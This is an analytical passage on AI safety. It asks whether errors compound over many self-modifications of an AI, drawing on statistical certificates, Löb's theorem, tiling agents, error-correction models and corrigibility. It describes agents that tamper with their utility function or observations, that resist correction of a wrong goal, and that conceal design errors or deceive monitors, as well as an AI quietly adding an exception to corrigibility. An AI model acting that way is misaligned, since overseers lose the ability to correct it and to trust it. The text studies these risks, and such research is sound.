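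Neither paper offered a way to reach the targets by testing. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing choices: relax the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or stop trying to establish it by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on such extreme software reliability. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, let designers assume a failure probability no lower than 10^-4 each time a safety program has to act, and separate safety mechanisms had to supply the rest of the required reliability. Littlewood and Strigini also recommended simple designs, small changes to trusted ones, and safety monitors as independent as possible of the main system. For a self-modifying AI, the equivalent would be an arrangement in which a bad step is not fatal. This would remove the assumption that errors are irreversible, rather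 than try to make p tiny.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers now let engineers simulate very large numbers of tests, but that the weak point then becomes whether the testing equipment, and the procedure that judges each result right or wrong, can be trusted completely. This matters more for an AI's goals than for an autopilot, because a correct result is much harder to specify. They also rejected a single numerical limit for all software, since what an engineer can establish depends on the system and the available evidence. They added that good engineering practice, including proof, is mainly evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than that it fails at some small rate. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, such evidence would raise the initial probability of "no flaw".

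### Certificates for a whole series of changes

Since 2025, researchers have returned to Steinhardt's suggestion and applied statistical guarantees to agents that change themselves. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a test that compares each proposed version with the current one on fresh cases.

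The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly stakes part of it on the new version scoring higher in the next case. If the new version is no better on average, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α units is at most α. The system adopts the change only if the money reaches that amount. Because this limit applies however long the test runs, testers can check the result as often as they like and stop once they have enough evidence. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

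The α for each attempt comes from a fixed budget. With a budget of 1 per cent, attempt k may use an α of 0.01/(k(k + 1)), which is 0.5 per cent for the first attempt and 0.17 per cent for the second. These add up to 1 per cent over an endless series. The chance that the AI ever adopts a change that is not an improvement is then at most 1 per cent, even if the attempts are not independent.

The number of test cases needed grows slowly with the number of attempts, because testing to a higher level of confidence takes relatively few extra cases. By a formula in the same paper, about 200,000 cases are enough to give a one-point improvement in the score an even chance of acceptance at the first attempt, and about 1.2 million are enough at the billionth. This counters the claim that small risks must add up to near-certain failure when tests are the only safeguard.

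However, this answer applies only to average scores. A change that raises the average by a point but causes a catastrophe in one case in a trillion counts as an improvement, so the test correctly passes it. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. They also assume that the scoring measure stays the same throughout and that the fresh cases represent the conditions that matter. Yudkowsky's complaint about average fitness therefore still applies, as does his doubt about whether such assumptions are true.

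A lifetime budget also limits progress. If the evidence available for each attempt has a fixed limit, of a kind the paper defines, the expected number of changes the AI ever adopts is finite. To keep improving, the AI must keep finding stronger evidence.

The experiments are more limited than the theory. In 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, a quick screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 per cent of runs. The budgeted test accepted none, but used about nine times as many comparisons. By the rule of three, no errors in 2,000 runs shows only that the error rate per run is below about 0.15 per cent. Testing every change at a fixed 5 per cent level, with no lifetime budget, also produced no errors in these simulations and used fewer comparisons than the budgeted test. A trial with an image-recognition model consisted of two attempts, one accepted and one rejected.

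Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, consider a lifetime limit on any error too strict because it blocks useful changes. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that reduce performance by more than a set tolerance. In tests where language-model agents revised their own prompts and tools, on average 2.78 per cent of the updates TRUST accepted made the agent worse, compared with 45.59 per cent under a rule that accepted any apparent gain. This is a large practical improvement, and limiting the share of harmful updates is a sensible aim where later updates can make up for a bad one. It offers little protection against irreversible failure, since 3 per cent of a billion accepted updates is 30 million.

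The tolerance also allows drift. If each update may lose up to a tenth of a point, a hundred updates could together lose almost ten points without any of them breaking the rule. Statisticians who study the approval of changes to medical software call this bio-creep.

In all these schemes, the resources needed for checking limit how far an agent can safely go. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a general form of this limit for agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. The resources needed for verification and evaluation determine the highest performance that such agents can reach through reliable self-modification.

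The guarantee in *Statistical Gödel Machines* also requires that the AI cannot change certain parts of the system, including the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of how much of the error budget remains. Replacing the evaluator needs a separate argument, because a certificate issued under the old evaluator does not justify the change. An AI that rewrites itself completely would eventually need such an argument.

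## Formal results on agents that modify themselves

Proof seemed to offer a guarantee that would hold even if an AI replaced the part of itself that evaluates changes. If a set of axioms implies that a new version will pursue the goal, the implication holds however much of the old version the new one replaces, including its proof checker. The same axioms can also justify every later modification.

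Let q be the chance that something all the steps share, such as an axiom, is wrong, and let r be the new risk that each step adds. As long as the risks are small, the total over N steps is about q + Nr. If q is 1 per cent and r is 10^-12, the total risk after a billion steps is about 1.1 per cent. Proof is meant to move risk from r to q.

### The construction and the theorem that blocks it

The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, like the one in Fallenstein's toy model, must have a proof before it acts. The proof must show that the action leads to a goal G, and the agent constructs it in a formal system T, which is a list of axioms and the rules for deriving theorems from them. Before the agent builds a successor with the same system, goal and rule for acting, it must prove that whatever the successor does will lead to G.

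Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict. The agent therefore cannot rely on knowing the successor's action c in advance and checking line by line the proof that c leads to G. It needs a general rule for inferring "c leads to G" from "T proves that c leads to G", whatever c turns out to be.

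Löb's theorem rules this out. It states that if T proves "if T proves X, then X", then T proves X itself. The proof uses a sentence S, built to be equivalent to "if T proves S, then X". Suppose that T proves "if T proves X, then X", and assume for the moment that T also proves S. Then T proves the equivalent statement, "if T proves S, then X". T also proves that it proves S, because its proof of S can be checked within T. From these two results T proves X, so X is true by the supposition. This reasoning can be carried out inside T, so T proves "if T proves S, then X" without the assumption that it proves S. That statement is equivalent to S, so T proves S, and therefore X.

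The argument works for any X, so an agent whose system contained the rule for every X could prove that 0 equals 1, or that setting fire to the building leads to G. The rule was meant to let the agent trust its successor, but it would make the agent's own proofs worthless.

A stronger system can prove something T cannot, which is that whatever T proves is true. Let T1 be T together with the rule that whatever T proves is true, let T2 be T1 together with the same rule for T1, and so on. An agent that reasons in T2 can approve a successor that reasons in T1, which can approve one that reasons in T. The series stops there because an agent that reasons in T cannot approve any successor of this kind. An AI that started a billion levels up could take a billion steps, but each step would reduce the number it could still take. It could never approve a successor whose reasoning was as strong as its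 own, even though self-modification is supposed to make it more intelligent.

### Fallenstein's repair

Fallenstein found a way for parent and successor to use the same system. The method replaces "this action is safe" with "this action is safe for κ steps", where κ is a whole number that the system leaves unspecified. The system gets one new rule: if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

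Suppose the parent considers building a successor that will act only on proof that its action is safe for κ steps. Under the new rule, the parent can conclude from such a proof that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. If the parent can also show that building the successor does no harm during the present step, the whole plan is safe for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps, which is what the parent had to prove. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor. Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the rule always yields a slightly weaker statement than the one the system proved.

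The rule can be shown to be sound by induction on κ. When κ is 0, the rule has no effect and the system contains nothing questionable. If the system's theorems are true when κ is 0, the rule is true when κ is 1, and the same reasoning extends to every larger whole number. The agent's proofs don't depend on the size of κ, so they hold for any number of steps. The agent cannot make the induction argument itself, because it would then have proved its own system consistent. Its designers can make the argument in a stronger system, but they have to believe that system's axioms.

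The repair suits goals that require avoiding something at every step better than goals of eventually achieving something, which are harder to divide into steps. The larger gap, which Fallenstein acknowledged, is that the construction does not handle probability. An agent in the physical world can almost never prove that an action will turn out well and can usually conclude only that it very probably will. If the agent accepts a small chance of error each time it approves a successor, and the errors are independent, each approval adds a fresh risk and the billion-step argument applies again.

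### Risks that proof does not remove

The objection that proofs and computers also fail is correct, but how much it matters depends on whether a failure belongs to q or to r. A false axiom belongs to q, and so does a bug in the proof checker if every version uses the same checker. Hardware faults belong to r because they can occur at any step. However, a flipped bit does harm only when it makes a bad change appear proved, which is much rarer than the flip itself. Over a billion steps, hardware faults are therefore more manageable than a false axiom or a shared checker bug.

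New axioms are harder to deal with. An AI that moves to a new kind of processor needs assumptions about how that processor behaves, and an AI that learns physics will use what it has learned in its reasoning. It cannot in general prove the new axioms from the old ones. Suppose an AI adopts a thousand new axioms over a billion steps, and each has a 10^-5 chance of being wrong in a way that ruins its goals. Together, they add about 1 percentage point to the total risk. The relevant N is then the number of times the axioms change, which may be far smaller than the number of code changes but is unlikely to be zero.

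The heating system that switched to Fahrenheit shows how such an error gets past a proof. An early version could validly prove that its successor would hold the thermometer reading at 20, because the successor does hold it there. The proof would reveal the fault only if the axioms described how readings relate to air temperature and someone had correctly updated that description when the software changed. Even a perfect proof checker can't detect that a statement no longer means what was intended.

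### Agents that judge changes by their present goals

An agent can also judge a change to itself without proof, by comparing what it expects to happen with and without the change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this comparison protects the agent's goal. In their model, an agent receives between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step. It multiplies utility t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later utility counts for less. The most discounted utility the agent can expect from the whole future is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 units if γ is 0.99.

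At every step, the agent acts on the world and can also change its policy or its utility function in any way. A policy is a complete rule for turning past observations into actions. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a modification here, because an agent that responds differently after new observations is still following the same policy. This definition is much narrower than the one under which almost every program modifies itself.

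The model has three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best option is to give itself a function that assigns 1 to everything, after which it may do anything. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function, but it predicts that it will keep following its current policy even if it replaces that policy. It therefore cannot distinguish harmless modifications from ruinous ones, and may make either. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts what it will do after a modification.

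Only realistic agents are safe. To prove that they are, suppose such an agent is choosing the best possible action and considers a successor policy that would act worse than the best in some situation that could arise. The agent foresees this and gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the successor's expected utility is strictly lower than that of a policy without the defect, and the agent doesn't choose it. The next version is therefore also an optimal agent, and by the same reasoning the goal survives any number of steps. In the report's terms, p is exactly zero. The agent can still make useful changes, such as a rewrite that runs faster.

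The zero comes from assuming an optimal agent that foresees the effect of every modification and so never makes one by mistake, whereas the billion-step argument is entirely about mistakes. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, and they name as the next task an agent that has to learn what its modifications will do. Their theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with its observations. The realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might still alter the program that runs the board so that it appears to have won.

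The theorem also implies that an agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to change it, because the correction is a loss by its current standard. The same problem arises if designers plan for the utility function to change as the agent learns, because the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning.

### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but dropped the assumption that the agent is perfect. They considered four faults separately: choosing slightly suboptimal actions, having a slightly wrong utility function, having slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and discounting the future too heavily. For each fault, they calculated how much of the value from step t onwards the agent could lose in the worst case.

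The table gives their limits and a worked example for each with γ = 0.99, where an agent can lose at most 100 units. The heavy-discounting case has its own scale because its correct discount factor is different.

| Fault | Limit on the loss, measured at step t | Worked case | Does it grow with t? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.01 at step 1, 1.5 at step 501, all 100 from step 918 | Yes, exponentially |
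| Utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.001: 0.2 | No |
| Beliefs wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.001: 18 | No |
| Discount factor 0.99 where 0.999 is correct | Depends on both factors | 867 out of 1,000 | No |

The loss grows only when the agent chooses imperfectly, and it grows because the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of γ, an agent at step 1 counts a loss of δ at step t as only γ^(t−1)δ. If it tolerates errors of up to ε, it can accept a modification whenever this discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows with t.

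For example, suppose the agent replaces itself at the first step with a version that performs perfectly for 917 steps and then achieves nothing. Measured from step 1, the loss is 100 × 0.99^917, or just under 0.01 units, so an agent with an ε of 0.01 may accept it. If the agent could not modify itself, it would apply the same standard again at step 918 and could lose no more than 0.01 units from there.

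Here, unlike in the billion-step argument, a single bad modification can cause the whole loss without any chance event. The formula includes the time and the discount factor but not the number of modifications. An agent with γ = 0.99 that had to last a billion steps would need an ε smaller than 10 to the power of minus four million for the limit to be useful. If γ were 1 − 10^-9, so the agent looked about a billion steps ahead, the same billion steps would multiply ε by only 2.7. The danger is greatest for an agent that plans over a short period and keeps running long after it. Designers might well build such an agent, since Tětek and colleagues point out that they may introduce discounting simply because optimising over the long term takes too much computation.

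The same tolerance also allows the failure Yudkowsky had in mind. Tětek and colleagues note that their limit for imperfect choice holds on average, so the agent may lose far more after an unlikely observation. Suppose that at each step an intact agent accepts a one-in-a-million chance of permanent ruin, after which it gains no utility. With γ equal to 0.99, the chance of ruin across all future steps reduces its expected utility from 100 to about 99.99. The agent therefore stays within 0.01 units of the best possible result for as long as it is intact. But it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million steps and practically no chance of lasting a billion. For small risks, the per-step failure probability that an agent of this type can tolerate is about ε(1 − γ)^2. With the same γ, keeping that probability to 10^-11 would require an ε of about 10^-7.

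The other three faults behave like a false axiom. An agent that has the wrong utility function but chooses perfectly pursues that function consistently, and the result for realistic agents implies that it never modifies itself in a way that would make matters worse according to that function. Its successors inherit the error at its original size. In the earlier sum, errors of knowledge go into q, and errors of choice can go into r.

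These losses do not accumulate, but they can still be large. An agent whose beliefs are wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point at each prediction can lose 18 per cent of the total, because it relies on long chains of predictions. Discounting the future too heavily can lose 87 per cent. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 slightly prefers 69 good steps followed by nothing to 69 empty steps followed by good ones for ever, and it loses that much if the correct factor is 0.999. The limits also assume that the error in the agent's knowledge stays below ε throughout. Nothing ensured this in the switch to Fahrenheit, which changed what the system's observations meant.

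When an agent has all four faults, the losses add up, and only the part due to imperfect choice grows. Tětek and colleagues observe that changing the agent's discount factor can improve the combined limit. Making the agent more patient slows the exponential growth, but it also makes the agent depend on longer chains of prediction, which increases the loss from its wrong beliefs.

These figures are all worst-case bounds, and Tětek and colleagues state explicitly that they do not claim every such agent will perform this badly. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human operators can correct it. For future work, they suggest a model with random errors that are usually small and occasionally large. Such a model would be closer to the billion-step argument, which is about probabilities rather than the largest error a rule allows. They also ask whether an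 agent that knew how imperfect it was would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors.

### Tiling results for agents that use probability

Research on tiling has meanwhile turned to agents that reason probabilistically. *Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents. Armstrong did not show that these agents tile, but Demski and his co-authors sketch proofs that some of them do. In their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance.

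Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation it would face. In one version of the theory, it chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. If such an agent is rewarded only for what it does and not for how it thinks, it never has a positive reason to modify itself, because it could produce the same outward behaviour without doing so. For example, a robot that would gain by rewiring its circuits could instead pretend to rewire them and then act as the rewired robot would.

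Demski and his co-authors find the result unsatisfying because no powerful agent could work out its response to every possible situation in advance, and an agent that did so would never have to trust a later decision. They therefore consider an agent that decides one case at a time, but this creates other problems. Suppose, for example, that someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, then wipes its memory of the choice and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that its other self probably chose red, it will choose red too. It would then do better to modify itself to always press green.

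A tiling result for this agent has to exclude such traps. The simplest way is to assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent also rates each action in that policy at least as highly as its own action. Demski and his co-authors call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", since it amounts to assuming the agent believes its decisions are good. They replace it with several narrower assumptions. The most important, Faith in Joint Argmax, is roughly that the agent trusts itself to find the best combination of two choices before it knows what that combination is.

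Two features of the model limit its relevance to the billion-step argument. Each self-modification changes the agent's response to one situation and cannot force a further self-modification, so the model contains no long chains of changes. Every modification is also certain to work as the agent intends. The results are about whether an agent would want to change itself, but an agent that doesn't want to change its goals can still change them by accident.

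### Whether small errors still add up

The sketches in *Understanding Trust* also require logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this requirement by letting the agent's faith in its joint choice fall short of the truth by up to ε. It shows that the agent will then value a self-modification at most ε above its best ordinary action. The proof is a chain of comparisons between expected utilities, and only one comparison is inexact, so the error does not grow. If two other comparisons are also inexact, the three errors add. For example, shortfalls of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 allow the agent to mistakenly prefer a self-modification by up to 0.006.

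This is much milder than exponential growth, but "additive" here describes the steps in an argument about one decision, not a series of successors. If an agent modifies itself a million times, and each change may be worse than leaving itself alone by up to a millionth of everything it values, the theorem doesn't rule out the losses adding up to everything it values. The losses might also partly cancel, or the agent might seldom come near the limit for each change.

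The paper then considers an agent that faces the same choices over many rounds and learns from the rewards. Under further conditions, its mistaken preference for self-modification, averaged over all the rounds so far, tends to zero. This does not limit the total error. If the error in round t is 0.01/√t, the average over a billion rounds is less than one in a million, but the sum is about 632 and keeps rising. If 0.01/√t were instead the chance of permanent failure in round t, failure would be practically certain. The fixed error budget in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* is a stricter kind of condition because it limits the total.

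Learning from reward also works only if the agent survives its errors well enough to learn from them. In one version of the result, the agent must keep trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though with decreasing frequency. It does not have to try any irreversible self-modification, because in the model each one has the same value as ordinary actions with the same outward effect, as with the robot and its soldering iron. This helps only where the equality is exact, and for a real AI it is uncertain whether a rewrite will have the same effect as the behaviour it rehearsed.

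The paper leaves open the question of successors that learn separately. Its proofs require the agent to draw its estimates from the same system of probabilities before and after a modification, and a successor that learned separately would have a different one. Abram Demski's more recent work addresses a similar problem. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme, he now uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to claims that a reasoner has not yet had time to prove or refute. He represents the progress of human science and philosophy as one such reasoner and the progress of AI as another, and tries to determine when one should trust the other.

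## Models of error correction

Tests and proofs are ways to prevent a bad step, but one participant in the 2013 debate over the institute's plan argued that a bad step need not be permanent. If the original designers left a problem unsolved, intelligent machines or people working closely with them might solve it in the fourth or tenth generation of the design. The participant said nobody could assume that a bug would survive a billion revisions "without it being discovered and fixed".

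Someone replied that Yudkowsky had been talking about self-modification, and that there is no reason to expect an AI to find a bug in the code it uses to decide how to modify itself. The bug might make the AI mistake faulty code for sound code, or lead it to add more bugs. The objector accepted that such a system might get worse, and claimed only that a small probability of failure need not compound, because a flawed AI might fix itself as it became more intelligent and learned more about its intended purpose.

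Another participant doubted that this would restore the right goal. Repeated repair might well make a clumsy system competent, since many different systems are competent. But very few of them pursue the intended goal, and nothing in the process favours that goal over any other. Learning the intended purpose does not help by itself, because an AI can know what it was built to do without adopting that as its goal. The heating system could read its original specification, learn that its designers meant Celsius, and keep holding the building at 20 degrees Fahrenheit.

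The objector answered that an intelligent agent does not wander at random, and gave Google and hedge funds as examples of complex, messy systems that are growing towards machine intelligence while trying to preserve what they value. These examples are weaker than they seem, because owners, customers and courts can notice when a company goes astray, while a self-modifying AI may have nobody outside it who can do the same.

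A corrector is any process, inside or outside the AI, that detects and repairs errors in the AI's goals. It detects errors by comparing the goals with a fixed standard, called its reference. A bug in the AI's bug-finding code damages the corrector. An AI that repairs its skills but not its goal has a working corrector but no reference for the goal.

### Martingales and the chance of never failing

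Steinhardt's martingale allows for both errors and repairs, because it limits only the average outcome of a step. Fallenstein derived the result from a story about a civilisation that wants to survive forever. At time t it controls a share X(t) of the universe's resources, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and if the share ever reaches 0 it stays there. Suppose the civilisation finds a strategy under which its expected share at any later time t′ is at least its present share. Outcomes in which the share is 0 add nothing to the expected value, and no other outcome can count for more than 1, so the expected value cannot exceed the probability that the share is above 0. Therefore

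P(X(t′) > 0) ≥ E[X(t′)] ≥ X(t).

Since a share of 0 is permanent, a civilisation with anything left at t′ has never fallen to 0. Its chance of never failing is therefore at least its starting share, and the same reasoning applies to an AI's quality score. (Steinhardt pointed out that the proper name for a process that never falls on average is a submartingale. In a supermartingale, 1 would stand for failure and the score would never rise on average.)

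Suppose an AI starts at 0.99 and each step moves its score up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. It has a 99 per cent chance of reaching 1 before it reaches 0, and it can recover from a drop to 0.95 along the way. Once the score is 1, however, it cannot rise, so the condition rules out any chance of a fall at every later step.

This partly supports Fallenstein's complaint that the martingale restates the problem. Steinhardt's rule is that an AI must balance each risk against the information it gains. To apply the rule, he suggested that designers write down a potential function, a single quantity that combines the risk to humanity with the AI's information about the world and about what people want. The AI would then take only actions that do not raise this quantity on average. An experiment with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin would be acceptable if its results would reduce later risk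 by at least that much.

Yudkowsky did not see where the basic statistical guarantees for this would come from. He thought that testing could supply them only if the cases were independent and identically distributed, since otherwise "every context shift breaks the guarantee". Steinhardt replied that not all statistical tests need that assumption. The betting test in *Statistical Gödel Machines* does not need it, because the gambler's money is a supermartingale when the new version is no better, but the test still needs representative cases. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes a design that avoids some context shifts by letting the agent alter only a small steering adapter and the versioned code around its frozen base model.

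Steinhardt also required the averages to come from a probability distribution that we have reason to think is well calibrated. An AI that scores itself might not meet this requirement. The heating system in Fahrenheit, for example, has an almost perfect score by its own calculation.

### Repair against lock-in

A simple model shows roughly how much repair can achieve. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI. At each step, an AI with sound goals makes an error with probability 10^-3. While the error remains, a corrector repairs it at each step with probability 0.9, and it becomes irreversible with probability 0.009, perhaps because the AI has begun to protect its changed goal. Otherwise, the error carries over to the next step.

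Every open error is eventually either repaired or locked in. The chance of lock-in is 0.009/(0.9 + 0.009), or about 1 in 100. Irreversible failures therefore occur at a rate of about 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5 per step, and the survival formula applies as before, with this rate in place of p.

| Chance of repair per step | Chance of lock-in per step | Irreversible failures per step | Loss over 1,000 steps | Loss over 1 million steps |
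|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Every error is irreversible | 10^-3 | 63% | practically 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 9.9 × 10^-6 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 9.0 × 10^-6 | 0.9% | 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 10^-6 | 0.1% | 63% |

Repair makes this AI last about a hundred times as long. Over a thousand steps, that reduces a probable disaster to a small risk, but over a million steps it makes almost no difference. The objector was therefore right that one can't infer the failure rate directly from the error rate, but the risk still compounds as long as some fixed share of errors escapes repair. To keep the loss over a billion steps to 1 per cent, the chance of lock-in would have to be about 9 × 10^-9 per step.

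Once most errors get repaired quickly, better repair hardly lowers the failure rate. Raising the chance of repair from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it by less than a tenth, whereas making lock-in ten times rarer lowers it tenfold. The record of past repairs can also mislead observers. Someone who watches the AI for 1,000 steps will typically see about one error, see the corrector repair it, and conclude that the system is robust.

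Some errors may be impossible to repair from the moment they occur, because they damage the corrector or because the corrector cannot detect them. In this model, if one error in twenty is of this kind, such errors cause irreversible failures at a rate of 5 × 10^-5 per step, five times the rate from all other causes. The reply about bugs in the bug-finding code describes this situation.

### Christiano's case for a few well-watched steps

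Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that there are few dangerous steps and that lock-in is rare. He wrote that bugs are not catastrophic while people still do most of the work of designing AI. Once AI does most of it, ten improvements of 30 per cent each make the system more than 13 times as efficient and leave the earlier work obsolete. He therefore considered talk of "billions" of changes misleading and wrote that even the most extreme case might involve only "tens".

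An AI could save up small improvements and install them as a package once they were together worth 30 per cent. Christiano calculated that this would slow progress by less than a quarter, because the best available system would never be more than 30 per cent better than the one in use. At 30 per cent each, a billionfold gain in efficiency takes only 79 packages. Over a hundred steps, the AI in the lock-in model has a 9.5 per cent chance of failing if nothing repairs its errors, and about a 0.1 per cent chance if a corrector does.

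This count leaves out changes that affect what an AI pursues without making it more efficient, such as those from learning while it works. Christiano answered the worry about many small parts by arguing that a change is not doomed just because it can be divided into smaller ones. Ordinary software updates contain many small features, and when related changes fail, they tend to fail together.

Christiano thought that the main danger of lock-in came from design errors that conceal themselves, presumably because the new AI has a motive to hide them. Such an error has to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimises. Avoiding this kind of bug is probably much easier than writing software with no bugs at all. Earlier versions can also watch their successors at work. When a change brings only a small gain, the old version is still capable enough to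 listen to the new one's arguments and judge its finished work. Even a system that wanted to deceive its monitors would have to work out when deception would benefit it, and the monitors could observe that calculation.

Christiano added that the worst bugs occur in computer security, where attackers search for improbable cases that break a program. AI design generally has no such attacker. The closest equivalent is the AI's own drive to maximise its goals, which he did not consider similar enough to matter. He accepted that many safe designs are close to dangerous ones, but he thought designers could choose a design with no deceptive neighbours, so that any slip on the way to a deceptive system would produce something broken or obviously malignant. These are reasons to expect a low rate of lock-in, but he presented his view as an intuition, and his arguments don't provide a figure for the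 model.

He also thought that humans could safely leave much of the problem to an AI. If an AI shares our values and estimates probabilities as well as we do, it will judge the risk of a new successor as well as we would, and take only risks worth taking. It might have to reject so many risky changes that less careful competitors, who let their systems' values shift, would overtake it. But an AI as good as people at engineering reliable systems could work on that difficulty as well.

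Christiano considered an AI that wrongly rejects some valid way of reasoning and designs successors that reject it too. He doubted that this error would last, because a system trying to predict accurately will adopt whatever reasoning helps it do so. That is plausible because predictions can be checked against what happens, but no comparable check exists for a wrong goal. Delegating work to an AI that shares our values is reasonable only if its goals are still intact when it takes over.

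### Drift, and what a corrector pulls towards

The lock-in model treats every error as complete. A better model for drift measures how far the AI's goals have moved, with 0 for the original goals and 1 for unrecognisable goals. Each step adds a random error, typically 0.001 in either direction. These errors partly cancel, so the typical deviation after N steps is 0.001 × √N, which is about 0.03 after a thousand steps, 1 after a million and 32 after a billion.

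Now suppose a corrector removes 1 per cent of the deviation at every step. If v is the variance (the average squared deviation), it stops growing when the part that the corrector removes equals the part that new errors add:

v = 0.99² × v + 0.001²

This gives a typical deviation of about 0.007. The AI reaches this level within a few hundred steps and stays there, whether it takes a thousand steps or a billion. A weak pull that acts all the time therefore removes the dependence on N, which repairing complete errors does not.

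| Error at each step | Deviation after a million steps without a corrector | Deviation when each step removes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Random, typically 0.001 | about 1 | about 0.007 |
| Always 0.001 in the same direction | 1,000 | 0.1 |

A constant bias is much more harmful than random error of the same size. The deviation grows to 0.1 and stays there, because at that point the 1 per cent that the corrector removes at each step equals the 0.001 that the bias adds. Such a bias could arise if changes that make an AI slightly more eager to acquire resources also tend to improve its test scores.

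The pull may also work only near the original goals. Suppose the AI starts to resist correction once it drifts past a certain distance, and crossing that edge is irreversible. If the random errors follow a bell curve and the edge is at 0.035, an AI that could always come back would be past the edge at several hundred of a billion steps, so the AI is practically certain to cross it at least once. If the edge is at 0.07, the chance of ever crossing it in a billion steps is less than one in ten trillion. But a constant bias of 0.001 would carry the AI over either edge, and a single large error could too.

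This model's results depend on the corrector comparing each version with the original goals. If each version instead compares its successor with itself, it can remove most of the latest error but none of the deviation it has inherited. Even if it removes 99 per cent of every new error, the typical deviation grows with the square root of N, to 0.01 after a million steps and 0.32 after a billion. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion similarly said that an AI goes on a random walk if it builds each successor from its current best guess about values, while successors that all defer to the same abstract target can converge on it.

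### The basin of attraction around corrigibility

Christiano proposed using the AI's human overseer as the reference. A corrigible AI, as he uses the word, helps its overseer notice and correct mistakes, including mistakes in the AI itself. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, by Wei Dai, quotes his explanation of why this should stop errors from building up. Agents generally prefer to build agents that share their preferences, so if an AI starts with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion will persist, or drift further if later agents also fail to pass on their values correctly.

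A corrigible AI prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even though it understands those preferences imperfectly. It knows at least that the overseer would want its understanding to improve. A range of slightly wrong starting points, which Christiano called a basin of attraction, therefore leads towards the same place. Small errors would not throw a series of self-designed AIs off course, as long as the series did not "jump to a completely different part of the landscape".

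Max Harms's CAST proposal builds on the same idea and makes corrigibility the AI's only goal. Earlier proposals combined corrigibility with some other useful goal, which gave the AI reasons to resist correction. Under CAST, an almost corrigible AI has no competing goal to protect, so it should help its makers remove the remaining faults. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes a similar case for AIs that follow instructions safely. It argues that small flaws matter a great deal in an AI that optimises the long-term future extremely hard, but that building AIs to follow instructions safely allows more "error tolerance".

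However, the overseer's views can also change. One critic imagined an AI that answers all of a user's questions honestly and tries to argue as clearly as possible. As a side effect, its arguments become very persuasive, and the user comes to believe something false without noticing anything wrong. If corrigibility means deferring to the user as they are now, the AI is still corrigible and will help entrench the mistake. The critic argued that there is no basin of attraction if corrigibility instead means deferring to the user as they originally were. In the drift model, if an overseer's views move randomly by 0.0001 per step, they will typically have moved 0.1 after a million steps, and a perfectly corrigible AI will have moved with them.

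Another critic imagined an AI that has so far been corrigible to one person and comes to care about a second. It resolves to help the first person unless they try to hurt the second. The AI expects this exception never to matter, but it is no longer corrigible. The critic admitted that this was a made-up story about an AI with human feelings, and thought the original argument for the basin was one too. The story does show how an error could go unnoticed, since the AI behaves the same way until the exception applies.

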